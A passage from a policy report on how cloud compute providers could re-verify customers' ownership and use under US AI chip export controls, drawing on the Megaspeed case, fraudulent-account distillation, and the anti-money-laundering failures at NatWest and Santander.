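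A customer's owner could be added to the Entity List without any change in ownership. For example, a Singapore mapping firm that rents 800 H100s might have been 80% owned by an Indian company for ten years when BIS lists that company.

The table applies each test to these changes and to Tessaline's sale in month 13, assuming that Tessaline's Shenzhen parent is on no list.

| Test | Oravelle, October | Oravelle, December | Tessaline, month 13 | Mapping firm, March |
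|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft: must the customer report a new beneficial owner? | No | No | Only if somebody at the parent has substantial control | No |
| 2026 rule: is the headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country? | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 2026 rule, as a matter for inquiry: any ownership or control from a restricted country? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Affiliates Rule, if in force: do listed parties own 50%? | No, but a red flag | Yes | No | Yes |

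After December, companies on the Entity List own half of Oravelle, yet it would probably not count as a restricted company under the 2026 licence test. Its headquarters are still in Malaysia, and it has no obvious ultimate parent because no shareholder has more than 30%. That could change if the Shanghai firm also gained the right to appoint most of the board. Under the 2024 draft, Oravelle would have nothing to report after either sale, because nobody behind the Chinese firms reaches 25% and the founder's drop to 20% counts as removing an owner, not adding one.

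Conversely, Tessaline becomes a restricted company on the day of the sale, but the Affiliates Rule would not affect it until BIS listed its parent.

A provider can record the whole ownership chain, with each owner's share, headquarters and list status, and run every test on that one record. Only the inquiry into "any" ownership always requires the complete chain. If the provider has identified the people behind more than 75% of the shares, no unknown person can hold 25%, and if it knows that unlisted parties own more than half, listed ones cannot reach 50%.

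The mapping firm would pass every check that depends on a sale. The provider can catch the new listing only if it has stored the Indian company's name and compares stored owners with the lists whenever the lists change. A customer's result on the headquarters test can also change without a sale, if its parent company moves its head office to Shanghai.

### How the news could reach the provider

The customer is often the first to know about a change of owner, so the cheapest way for a provider to find out is a contract clause that requires the customer to report it. The Department of Commerce's 2024 draft included a narrow duty of this kind but set no deadline. A better clause would cover any shareholder who reaches 10%, any shareholder from a restricted country, and any change of ultimate parent or of the parent's headquarters. Sellers often have to keep a deal secret until it closes, so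 the clause could require notice on the day of closing, and an honest customer would then report the change without delay.

A dishonest customer would not tell the provider about a change of owner, and even an honest one may not hear about a sale higher up the ownership chain. If the Singapore holding company that bought Tessaline is itself sold a year later, Tessaline's direct shareholder stays the same, and its directors may learn about the sale from news reports.

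The provider can strengthen the clause by having the customer restate its ownership with every order and renewal. A new owner can easily stay silent, but a false statement on an order form is evidence of intent if officials investigate. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) goes further and describes compliance with the Affiliates Rule as impossible without ownership information from the customer, up to its ultimate beneficial owners.

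List updates are the fastest source that does not depend on the customer. The US government publishes additions, and software can compare them with a provider's records the same day. This comparison misses any owner the provider has not recorded. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that under the Affiliates Rule its consolidated screening list would no longer be exhaustive, because it would omit unlisted companies owned by listed ones. BIS said it might publish guidance on some of these companies or add them to the Entity List, but left exporters to identify the rest.

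Commercial databases can do much of the work of tracing ownership. Vendors assemble ownership chains from registers and other sources, and some already calculate 50% holdings for companies that have to follow the Treasury's similar sanctions rule. This saves a provider from searching several countries' registers for one customer. However, the data lags ownership changes by the delay of the slowest register in the chain plus the time the vendor takes to update. Coverage of privately held companies is also thin because they publish little. A provider buying this data should ask when the vendor last confirmed each link, since one old link can make the whole chain out of date.

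Press reports and stock-exchange announcements can appear within hours of a large deal. If Tessaline's Shenzhen parent is publicly traded, it may have to announce the purchase to its exchange, in Chinese and under the holding company's name. A provider searching English-language news for "Tessaline" would miss the announcement. Small private sales usually get no coverage.

### What company registers record

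Company registers are the main independent check on what a customer says, but how useful they are depends on the country. In Singapore, a transfer of shares in a private company takes effect only when the registry updates its electronic list of shareholders, so a monthly search would reveal Tessaline's new holding company within a month. In Britain, a private company files its shareholder list once a year, so a sale just after filing can stay off the list for almost twelve months. British companies must report a new person with significant control, generally someone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, within weeks. But if nobody behind a foreign buyer reaches that level, there may be no name to report. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, does not collect shareholders' names.

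Congress tried to fill that American gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. From January 2024, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. The database was never public. Congress had opened it to the authorities and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The exemption therefore hurts compute providers mainly indirectly, because American companies no longer have to keep a federal ownership record up to date.

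The EU has moved from public registers of companies' beneficial owners to restricted ones. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a requirement that member states open these registers to the public, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy and data protection. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access almost at once. Directive (EU) 2024/1640 then gave access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaign groups and people who are about to do business with a company and want to rule out links to money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put those provisions into national law. A compute provider checking whether a customer has a parent company in Shenzhen does not clearly fit the last group, because its concern is export control. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also require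 companies to update their ownership information within 28 days of a change.

Entries in an ownership register can be false. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, found that the British register listed about 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two and some 335,000 companies that claimed to have no beneficial owner. Some of those claims may be correct, since not every company has an owner above the reporting threshold, but the infant owners suggest that nobody was checking what companies entered. Britain has required new directors and owners to verify their identity since November 2025, which should stop the crudest errors.

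*Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the London School of Economics, studied a separate British register of foreign companies that own land. Owner information was missing or not public for 71% of the properties held by overseas shell companies. Much of this was lawful because the rules kept details of trusts from the public, so the figure does not measure the rate of false filing.

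An ownership trigger depends on how soon a register records a sale, which neither study measured. The studies suggest that registers are better at showing that a company has a new shareholder than at showing who ultimately controls it. Evidence of a new shareholder may be enough for a provider, since it is a reason to ask the customer about its ownership.

### Nominees, offshore chains and unanswered questions

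Critics of ownership triggers can argue that the customers who matter most will defeat them. Suppose the Shenzhen company had bought Tessaline through a company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public cannot look up shareholders, instead of a holding company with a traceable parent. The provider would see a new shareholder in the Singapore register but could not find out who owned it. Or the Shenzhen company could have paid a Singaporean to hold the 70% in his own name under a private agreement. The provider would then find a local individual with a genuine passport and a clean record. BIS refers to opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate data in some countries.

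A provider need not treat missing ownership information as a clean result. The November 2026 rule presumes knowledge when a data center fails to answer its supplier's questions, and a provider could apply the same principle to its customers. If the chain of ownership ended in the British Virgin Islands, the provider would ask Tessaline for the holding company's shareholder list and refuse it more chips until the list arrived. An honest owner of an offshore company can usually obtain the list within days, but a dishonest one would have to forge it or refuse and lose the computing.

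The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2025), which represents American companies that do business with China, objected to this approach when BIS used it in the Affiliates Rule. It said its members were pausing or ending ordinary business, including in medical goods, because ownership information was "incomplete or unobtainable" and under Red Flag 29 they then had to get a licence or stop. It added that the Treasury publishes a single consolidated list and gathers its own ownership intelligence, while BIS leaves companies to work out indirect stakes in countries with little disclosure.

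That complaint is fair from an exporter with thousands of small customers but weaker from a compute provider with 20 large ones, which deals with each directly and can release chips in stages as answers arrive. The provider can also ask only for the information the test needs. If Tessaline shows that known, unlisted owners hold 80% of its shares, a gap in the remaining 20% hardly justifies cutting off a firm that hospitals depend on. BIS took a similar approach to Red Flag 29. According to Mondaq, the duty arises when an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a listed party owns part of the company but doesn't know how much. An exporter that still cannot find out may apply for a licence, and must explain what it tried and why it failed.

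The reply works much better against the offshore chain than against the nominee. A nominee gives a complete but false answer, so the provider has no blank to treat as a warning. Since 2025, Singapore has made public which directors and shareholders are nominees, but it tells only the authorities whom they act for, and it relies on nominees to declare themselves. A provider could ask how the Singaporean paid for 70% of the company, and whether anyone else can vote his shares or buy them from him at a fixed price. These questions might expose a former office manager with no apparent source for $20 million, but not a wealthy businessman who could plausibly have bought the firm for himself.

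A customer's failure to answer a question can warn the provider only if the provider has asked it. If the holding company above Tessaline changes hands offshore, the Singapore register will still show the same shareholder and the restricted-party lists won't change. Tessaline's directors may not know about the sale either. No event would prompt the provider to ask for a new shareholder list, so it would have to ask on a fixed date.

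## How much evasion starts after an account has been verified?

A provider has less reason to keep asking customers about owners and subtenants if restricted users mostly get in by lying when they open accounts. Critics of re-verification such as ITIF are thinking of impostors with false papers, while supporters worry about customers who pass honestly and then let somebody else use the chips. Public evidence doesn't show which is more common. Evasion here means getting round a restriction that applied at the time, whether in law or in the provider's own terms. Most of the documented Chinese use of rented American chips broke no US rule when it happened, so those users had no US rule to evade.

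### Chinese institutions and American clouds in 2024

In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases over the previous year. At least 11 state-linked entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. The report, which ran as VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, also pointed out that providing such access through the cloud did not violate US regulations. These are some of the cases it described:

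| Institution, 2024 | What it sought, and through whom | Position under US export rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, March | AWS account for servers with A100 and H100 chips, for 200,000 yuan ($27,996), through Yunda Technology | Lawful rental |
| Zhejiang Lab, April | AWS computing for 184,000 yuan; the lab says it did not go through with the purchase | Would have been lawful |
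| University of Science and Technology of China, March–April | 500 servers with eight A100s each, through a computing company in Hefei; Reuters could not identify the cloud provider | Lawful as a rental, but nobody has said where the chips were |
| Sichuan University, April–May | 40 million tokens (units of text) for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, through Xuedong Technology | Lawful, and access to models rather than chips |

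At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, the Shenzhen contract would pay for eight H100s for about a month, too little to set off any trigger based on size. The Hefei contract was for 4,000 A100s, or about 20 million TPP at 4,992 each, well above the limit in today's rule. In May 2024, weeks after the Hefei company won the tender, the United States put the university on the Entity List. If the cloud provider had re-screened its customers that month, it would probably have found nothing, because its customer was presumably the Hefei company, not the university.

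Contracts sometimes prohibited access that the law allowed. Amazon's Chinese-language posts named a Chinese gaming firm as a client using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although Anthropic's licence prohibited access from China. Amazon removed the post naming the firm after Reuters asked about it. If the firm's users were in China, they breached the licence, but Amazon is unlikely to have been deceived about the customer's identity, since it had advertised the firm as a client.

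### Megaspeed and rented capacity in Southeast Asia

Much larger sums went into renting chips in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review describes data centers being built in countries near China to supply Chinese companies with computing, and suggests there is little reason to smuggle chips when renting them is apparently lawful. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

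Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best-known supplier. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to the Associated Press (2026). Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

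Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, was one of Megaspeed's largest customers. It prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in the region, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Reuters later reviewed records of 110 contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. Two entries changed an existing computing agreement with Apex, adding a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. Even if each of the 440 systems held only eight B200 chips, the order would total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the current limit.

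Orders of that size would have set off a growth trigger, but Megaspeed would have learned nothing new about its customer, Apex. Singapore's company records list Alibaba Group Holding as Apex's ultimate holding company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). An ordinary sign-up check would have found the Chinese group behind Apex, and under the rules as the industry understood them, Megaspeed could have rented to Apex anyway.

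The criminal investigation of Megaspeed is about whether the company diverted the chips themselves to China. The Reuters documents do not show that any hardware went there or identify who finally used the computing. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported chips, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the chips left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The US Commerce and Justice departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed when they described their investigation on 16 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

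Whether all of this rental was lawful is now in dispute, because BIS's 50 percent reading of its 2023 rule would cover a data center that mainly served Apex. BIS also says that companies in violation should report themselves, according to WilmerHale. Apex's share of each data center is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS would count its rental as a breach. Nvidia told data center operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

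In either case, re-checking Apex in 2024 or 2025 would not have stopped the rental, because its identity was already clear and BIS had not yet published its interpretation. Apex's position changed in November 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect on the 19th and the United States added Apex and Megaspeed to the Entity List on the 23rd. Neither event involved a new owner or a new pattern of use, but re-screening existing customers whenever the rules or lists change would catch both.

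### Resale and subletting

A cloud customer that resells computing deceives the provider only if it conceals its clients. Yunda Technology may have been open about itself when it bought AWS access for Shenzhen University. If a reseller hides its clients, the provider's records of its name, owners and bank account are still correct. The provider may notice new login locations or a change in the type of work, but not if the clients connect through the reseller's own systems.

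A scheduled refresh works only if the customer answers honestly about subtenants, and a behaviour-triggered review works only if the subtenants' work looks different. Another check requires neither. Reuters found Amazon's name in tender documents in public databases, and Amazon could have searched the same databases for its own name and those of its resellers. This check works because Chinese public institutions publish their purchases, so it would miss a private company that rents through a friend's firm.

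Since November 2026 the rule has covered access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review. WilmerHale adds that it can also apply to a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company or supplies them to it. In that arrangement only the permitted customer's own engineers use the cluster, so checking the list of administrators would find nobody unexpected. The provider would have to ask who the model is being trained for, and perhaps ask to see the contract.

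The provider can also be the intermediary. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, treated Nvidia as the party that should have checked when he asked whether it knew its client or was selling to "pass-through shell companies". The Business Times' *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪* (2026), an article in Chinese, describes a journalist's visit on 11 November 2026 to the registered address of Swiftdata, the little-known firm that owns Megaspeed. The journalist found what appeared to be an interior-design company, whose co-founder denied knowing either firm. An address can be out of date for innocent reasons, but a supplier that made such a visit every year would at least have had a reason to ask about it.

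Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, one month after US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. The timing suggests that the inquiry prompted the decision, though The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the government's statement gives no reason for the decision. If a provider wants a restricted customer, its own re-verification can't help, and only its suppliers, auditors or governments can act.

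### Lending and selling an account

Here the account holder is an accomplice and only the provider is deceived. The customer's file doesn't change when the holder hands over the login, but the provider may later see a new device, a new country or new administrators, and perhaps a new payer if the holder doesn't want to advance the money. Banks call the equivalent a mule account.

A scheduled refresh should catch many sold accounts, because the sellers have already been paid and have little reason to answer the provider's emails. Someone who lends out an account for a monthly fee will answer every time, so a live check or a review after logins from new places has a better chance of catching them.

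Documented cases of evasion after verification are hard to find for large GPU clusters. ITIF predicted in 2024 that malicious users would buy verified accounts, which is plausible but not a documented case. The Shenzhen University tender may come closest, since it records spending on an "AWS account" obtained through Yunda. If Yunda opened the account in its own name and passed on the login, this was a form of account lending. If Yunda opened it in the university's name, this was an ordinary sale through an agent. The tender does not show which happened, and neither would have broken US export rules in March 2024.

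Lending is probably easier to hide on small accounts. A customer with hundreds of connected chips deals with the provider's staff, and the customer's engineers will call them when something fails. Support staff may notice if the callers don't work for the company that signed the contract. A customer with 16 chips may never speak to anyone at the provider.

### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an account deceives both the provider and the account holder. As with Tessaline's stolen password, the customer file stays accurate and only the technical records change. Besides unfamiliar logins, these records may show new access keys or machines in a region the customer has never used, and later a higher bill.

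Google's first Threat Horizons report, from November 2021, examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud. Attackers used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency, and in 58% of cases they downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of getting in. Weak or missing passwords accounted for nearly half of the break-ins. The sample is small and old, and it probably over-represents mining, which is easy to spot because it keeps processors constantly busy. Still, the speed of the downloads shows how little time there is for any re-check that starts with an email to the customer.

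Thieves have since begun targeting access to AI models. In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud-security company, described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models available to the victims, apparently to sell that access. It estimated that the victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. In early 2025 Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using exposed credentials to get into customers' AI services and reselling the access. Both cases combine account takeover with resale, and they concern AI models more than rented chips.

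Account takeover is a poor way to get a large cluster for long. At $5 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $91,000 a day, which few victims would overlook for a whole billing month, and many accounts could not order that many chips. A cyber actor who needs a few servers for an afternoon faces neither obstacle. The re-check suited to takeover is an automatic one that reacts to unusual logins and spending within minutes and asks the account holder to confirm them through a second channel.

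### Fraudulent accounts at AI developers

AI developers have published much larger counts of false accounts than any compute provider, but those accounts gave access to finished models, not to chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI made a similar allegation about ChatGPT to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the counts come from the accusers themselves.

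The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not an alarming number for one busy user. Anthropic says it noticed the networks by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic (Business Standard, *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*). Commercial proxy services ran many of the accounts and resold the access. One such network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries*, 2026). Rechecking each holder's passport would have achieved little against a network that could replace its accounts so easily.

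This supports the view that evasion happens mainly at sign-up, at least where accounts are cheap and plentiful. But "fraudulent" may cover more than one route. In September 2026 Anthropic made further accusations against seven Chinese developers, including one campaign of 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's report, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. Stolen cards are usually used to open false accounts, while a stolen key lets someone take over a genuine customer's account.

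GPU clusters are harder to collect in this way. A company could pass 12 million TPP by renting one eight-GPU H100 server through each of 95 accounts, but each account would cost about $350,000 a year, which a stolen card would not cover for long. The servers could not train one large model together, but they could run many copies of a trained one. A provider that looks only at its biggest accounts would miss this. The method that exposed the networks at Anthropic, looking for accounts that share payers and habits, would work well here.

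In August 2024 Anthropic told Reuters that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use Claude if they were in a supported country, but by February 2026 it no longer served them. A subsidiary in Singapore that signed up truthfully in 2024 would have become ineligible without doing anything, and only a review of existing customers would have found this.

### Why nobody has a reliable share

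Until November 2026 there was hardly any reason to count cases of evasion, because renting compute to a Chinese company was apparently lawful. A provider that discovered a Chinese company was behind a customer's account had nothing to report, and prosecutors had nothing to charge. The US government's statement on Megaspeed mentions seventeen defendants in six other investigations, all over alleged chip smuggling. Singapore's 41 charges against one executive in November 2026 likewise concern purchases of 917 servers. These figures measure the movement of hardware, not who logs in to it.

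The routes also differ in how often anyone discovers them. The owner of a stolen account complains about the bill, and a false sign-up often ends with a disputed card payment. When an account is resold or lent, the people who know about it have little reason to report it. Any count based on detected cases will therefore overstate the share of thefts and fake accounts and understate the share of resale and lending, by an unknown amount.

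The answer also depends on whether one counts accounts or computing. Suppose thieves take over 1,000 accounts in a year and run eight GPUs on each for two days, using 384,000 chip-hours in total. Suppose also that a single customer sublets 200 GPUs for the whole year, or about 1.75 million chip-hours. Takeovers make up 99.9% of the evading accounts in this example but only 18% of the chip-hours. Computing is the more relevant measure for export controls, whereas a police officer tracing attacks cares more about the number of accounts.

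Finally, critics and supporters of re-verification can classify the same case differently. A front company may register truthfully and pass every check while intending from the first day to serve somebody else. Critics could call this a failure at sign-up, because a better question about the end user might have exposed it. Supporters could reply that there was no subtenant, traffic or payment to examine on the first day. The supporters' argument is stronger, because a provider can only look for evidence that exists, whatever the customer intended.

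Below is a rough judgement of what share of the illicit computing each route supplies to the three types of customer that governments want to find. It is based on the cases above and on what each customer needs, not on measurement.

| Customer | False details at sign-up | Resale or a front company | Lent or sold account | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber actor | Large share | Moderate | Small to moderate | Large share |
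| Restricted company that wants a big cluster | Small | Probably more than half | Small | Close to none |
| Undisclosed developer of a very large model | Small | Moderate | Small | Close to none |

The last row amounts to little because such a developer may only need to be vague about its project. The judgement about restricted companies is the most important for chip controls and also the least certain. These companies had little need for front companies while they could rent openly, so the record up to 2026 probably understates how many will use fronts now. Some may instead rent in the United States, which would be lawful under the National Law Review's reading of the new rule.

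The rule's February 2027 deadline could produce better data, because licence applications from existing data centers will give BIS a first partial count of open rental. If that rental then falls sharply while new customers with no visible Chinese owners start using similar amounts of computing in the same data centers, the most likely explanation would be resale. To detect this pattern, BIS would have to compare the licence files with the providers' billing records.

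## Did continuing checks work for banks?

Banks have run continuing checks on customers for about two decades, while compute providers are only now considering them, so the banks' record is the best available test of such checks. In two British cases, customers moved hundreds of millions of pounds through accounts meant for far less, while the banks' staff and software repeatedly raised alarms.

### How banks came to keep checking

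Banks' duty to keep checking customers comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. FATF publishes standards, and governments write them into national law. In its 2003 edition, FATF told governments to require "ongoing due diligence" from banks. The duty is now in Recommendation 10 of the 2012 edition, which FATF has since amended several times (FATF, 2012). Banks must check throughout the relationship that transactions fit what they know about the customer and its business. They should also review their records to keep them current, particularly for riskier customers. FATF doesn't specify how often.

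Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2007 contained both halves of this duty, and a bank that neglected either committed a crime.

The United States adopted an explicit rule later, when the Treasury's FinCEN issued one in 2016 and gave banks until May 2018 to comply. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain that a bank must understand what an account is for, watch it for suspicious transactions and update the customer's information "on a risk basis". The bank uses what the customer says at opening, such as how many deposits it expects to make in a month, as a baseline. If activity departs from it, the bank may need to update the customer's file, including its record of the beneficial owners.

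In August 2020 FinCEN confirmed that banks do not have to update customer files on a fixed schedule. A bank must update a file when its normal monitoring finds a relevant change, and may add periodic reviews if it thinks the risk justifies them. US law therefore requires only event-triggered updates, whereas the EU will also limit the time between updates from July 2027.

FinCEN relaxed the rule further in February 2026. Until then, a bank had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened another account. This event trigger was crude, since a company's fifth account required the same check as its first, but it still made banks re-verify owners. Banks may now limit the check to a company's first account, to cases where they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and to whatever their own risk procedures require. FinCEN described the old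 requirement as burdensome and duplicative.

A US bank may also rely on what a customer's representative says about the customer's owners, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it. If a company like Tessaline were sold quietly and kept using its account as before, its bank would know of no such facts.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

Fowler Oldfield, a small gold dealer, applied for an account at NatWest, one of Britain's largest banks, in 2011. The bank refused at first because of the risk, but accepted in November after the relationship manager, the employee who looked after the account, resubmitted the application. He recorded that the company expected sales of £15 million a year and that the bank would handle no cash for it.

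Over the next five years Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, about £264 million of it in cash. NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences, and the judge noted that this was the first criminal conviction of a bank under the 2007 regulations (Cockerill, 2021, *Sentencing Remarks of Mrs Justice Cockerill*).

Between January 2012 and early November 2013, the account looked fairly ordinary. It received more than £36 million electronically and paid out more than £25 million in cash. That fits a firm that buys gold for cash, although the bank had expected to handle no cash. The company then began depositing cash and sending the money electronically to suppliers of precious metals. Cash deposits rose from £148,760 in November 2013 to £2.35 million in June 2014, and peaked at £1.8 million in a day.

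Many staff noticed that the deposits were suspicious. Some branches received so much cash in black bin bags that the bags tore, and the safes were too small to hold it. Staff at a cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, reported an unusual number of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested long storage, and set up a team to monitor the deposits. The manager of the Basingstoke cash centre called it the most suspicious activity he had seen. Other branches took in between £12 million and £43 million and reported nothing.

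Between November 2013 and June 2016, staff filed 11 internal reports and the monitoring software raised 10 alerts. Investigators closed them. None of the 19 investigations between the change in November 2013 and a review in March 2016 considered whether the company's explanation for the cash was credible. The investigators had not seen the customer's file or risk rating, and they relied on the relationship manager, who told them in 2015 that there were no money-laundering concerns. Their office emphasised closing alerts within 30 days, and many staff put speed ahead of thoroughness. They also judged each alert without considering the earlier ones. The software learned from experience, so closing an alert made the next one less likely.

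The software also recorded cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques, so the stricter rules for cash did not apply. The bank sometimes switched off the rules for cheques too, in some cases because they produced too many alerts. In December 2013, a month after the cash began to arrive, a bulk clean-up of customer data cut Fowler Oldfield's rating from high risk to low. The company had been reclassified from precious metals to the wholesale of "metals and metal ores", and NatWest could not say definitively how the downgrade happened.

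NatWest's policy required a review of high-risk customers at least once a year, but Fowler Oldfield had no periodic review in almost five years. The bank did carry out two event-driven reviews. The first was well timed. It took place in late 2013, shortly after the cash deposits began, because the company had added two directors. But the analyst does not appear to have compared the relationship manager's description of the business with the transactions on the account. In the second review, in March 2016, the bank described the high use of cash as "common to the sector".

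In July 2014 the National Crime Agency (NCA), which receives banks' reports of suspected laundering, asked NatWest for information about the company because of the Scottish notes. Even this request did not prompt a review. The bank sent the NCA no suspicious activity report about Fowler Oldfield itself until the police told it about their investigation in June 2016, 31 months after the change. It then sent 13. According to the *Agreed Statement of Facts* signed by the bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial supervisor, courier companies collected another £23.3 million from the firm in about three weeks that summer, when NatWest was already cooperating with the police.

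Cockerill fined the bank £264.8 million after a one-third discount for its guilty pleas. The fine happens to be close to the amount of cash deposited. She also confiscated £460,047, the inflation-adjusted value of the fees the bank had earned, although it had lost money on the relationship overall because the company left a loan unpaid. She found no deliberate flouting of the rules.

A scheduled review would have had a good chance of working here, even if it was late. Cash deposits totalled about £9.8 million from November 2013 to June 2014, and roughly £191 million more arrived by June 2016. A competent review on the account's third anniversary, in November 2014, would probably have come before most of the money arrived. Sign-up checks in 2011 could hardly have worked, because there were no large cash deposits to find yet.

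### Santander and the translation service

The Santander case began with a weaker sign-up check. In May 2013 a company that the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) calls Customer A opened a business account with Santander UK, the British arm of the Spanish bank. The company said it was a translation service that would pay in about £5,000 a month. In fact it moved money on behalf of its own customers, a type of business Santander regarded as high risk and did not want.

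Some of the evidence was already in the bank's hands. The company register listed Customer A under financial intermediation, its web address included "FX", a common abbreviation for foreign exchange, and an insurance document described it as a travel agency. The staff who opened and checked the account either missed these discrepancies or ignored them. For about five months the transactions were small. The rest of the story runs as follows:

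| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | Large payments begin to pass through the account |
| November 2013 | Software raises an alert because transactions exceed £1.5 million in a month |
| March 2014 | An investigator opens the alert after about £26 million has passed through, suspects crime and recommends closure; nobody acts |
| September 2014 | A second alert, with the total over £86 million; the next investigator also suspects laundering but assumes that the closure is under way |
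| February 2015 | Staff report three large transfers; another investigator thinks the business may be legitimate but refers it for closure because Santander does not want such customers |
| April 2015 | A committee decides to close the account |
| September 2015 | The bank is ready to close it, but a law enforcement agency asks it to wait |
| December 2016 | The FCA writes to Santander about Customer A |
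| March 2017 | The relationship ends, after about £269 million |

The monthly total that set off the November 2013 alert was at least 300 times what Customer A had declared. The alert waited almost four months for an investigator because Santander had a backlog. In December 2012 the bank had 6,464 unexamined medium-risk alerts, the oldest 161 days old, and it automatically classed every alert on a small-business account as medium risk. Investigators emailed their recommendations to close accounts, but nobody was responsible for making sure the accounts were closed.

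Santander also could not explain why the software produced no alerts from January to August 2014, although transactions exceeded £1.5 million in every month between the two alerts.

The period after September 2015 is harder to blame on the bank, since the FCA accepts that the bank was right to keep the account open at first. The bank did fail to ask regularly whether the police still needed the account open. But 18 months had already passed between the first recommendation to close the account and the bank being ready to close it.

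The FCA fined Santander £107.8 million, reduced from £154 million because the bank settled early. The fine was for failings across its whole small-business portfolio, which had about 566,000 customers by 2017, rather than for one account.

### Alerts that led nowhere

At both banks, software or staff spotted the main customer within weeks of the change, but the process failed after that. The people who judged the alerts lacked the file, the time or the independence to reach a firm conclusion, and at Santander the bank did not act even when there was one. More alerts would not have helped much with either customer.

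That was not true of every account the FCA examined. Customer B, another supposed translation business, told Santander that it would pay in £15,000 a month and paid in £145,000 in October 2013 alone. Customer E expected an annual turnover of £250,000 and reached £4.9 million in 2013. Customer B's account set off no automatic alerts in about four and a half years, and Customer E's set off none in about three years, because the software ignored the expected turnover that Santander had collected from customers at sign-up.

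These cases show how continuing checks fail but not how often, because they come from prosecutors and a supervisor, who had no reason to write up the accounts where a check worked. Lack of money was not the main problem, at least at NatWest. Its parent group authorised £700 million of spending on anti-money-laundering systems between 2010 and 2015, a period that covers most of the Fowler Oldfield years.

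### Perpetual KYC in banks

Vendors promote perpetual KYC as a solution to customer reviews that happen late or never. The software automatically corrects routine facts in a customer's file and passes the rest to staff.

In January 2015 Santander adopted the usual three-tier review schedule, but it then exempted all medium- and low-risk customers in its retail and small-business division and relied on trigger events instead. A change of address or a request for a new product, for example, would prompt a new automatic risk rating. The bank wrote in an internal document that it had left out its existing customers "due to the costs involved" and that it expected most of them to change something in their profile over the next few years anyway.

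By August 2016 the system had rated only 36% of Santander's customers. Its triggers did not include changes in turnover or transaction alerts, the two events that mattered most for Customer A, and it had still not rated that company in December 2016. Customer B did change its details, so the system rated it in February 2016 and again a year later, both times as medium risk, although the bank already suspected it of laundering money. When Santander ran its existing customers through a simulation of the system without waiting for triggers, it found another 1,149 high-risk business customers.

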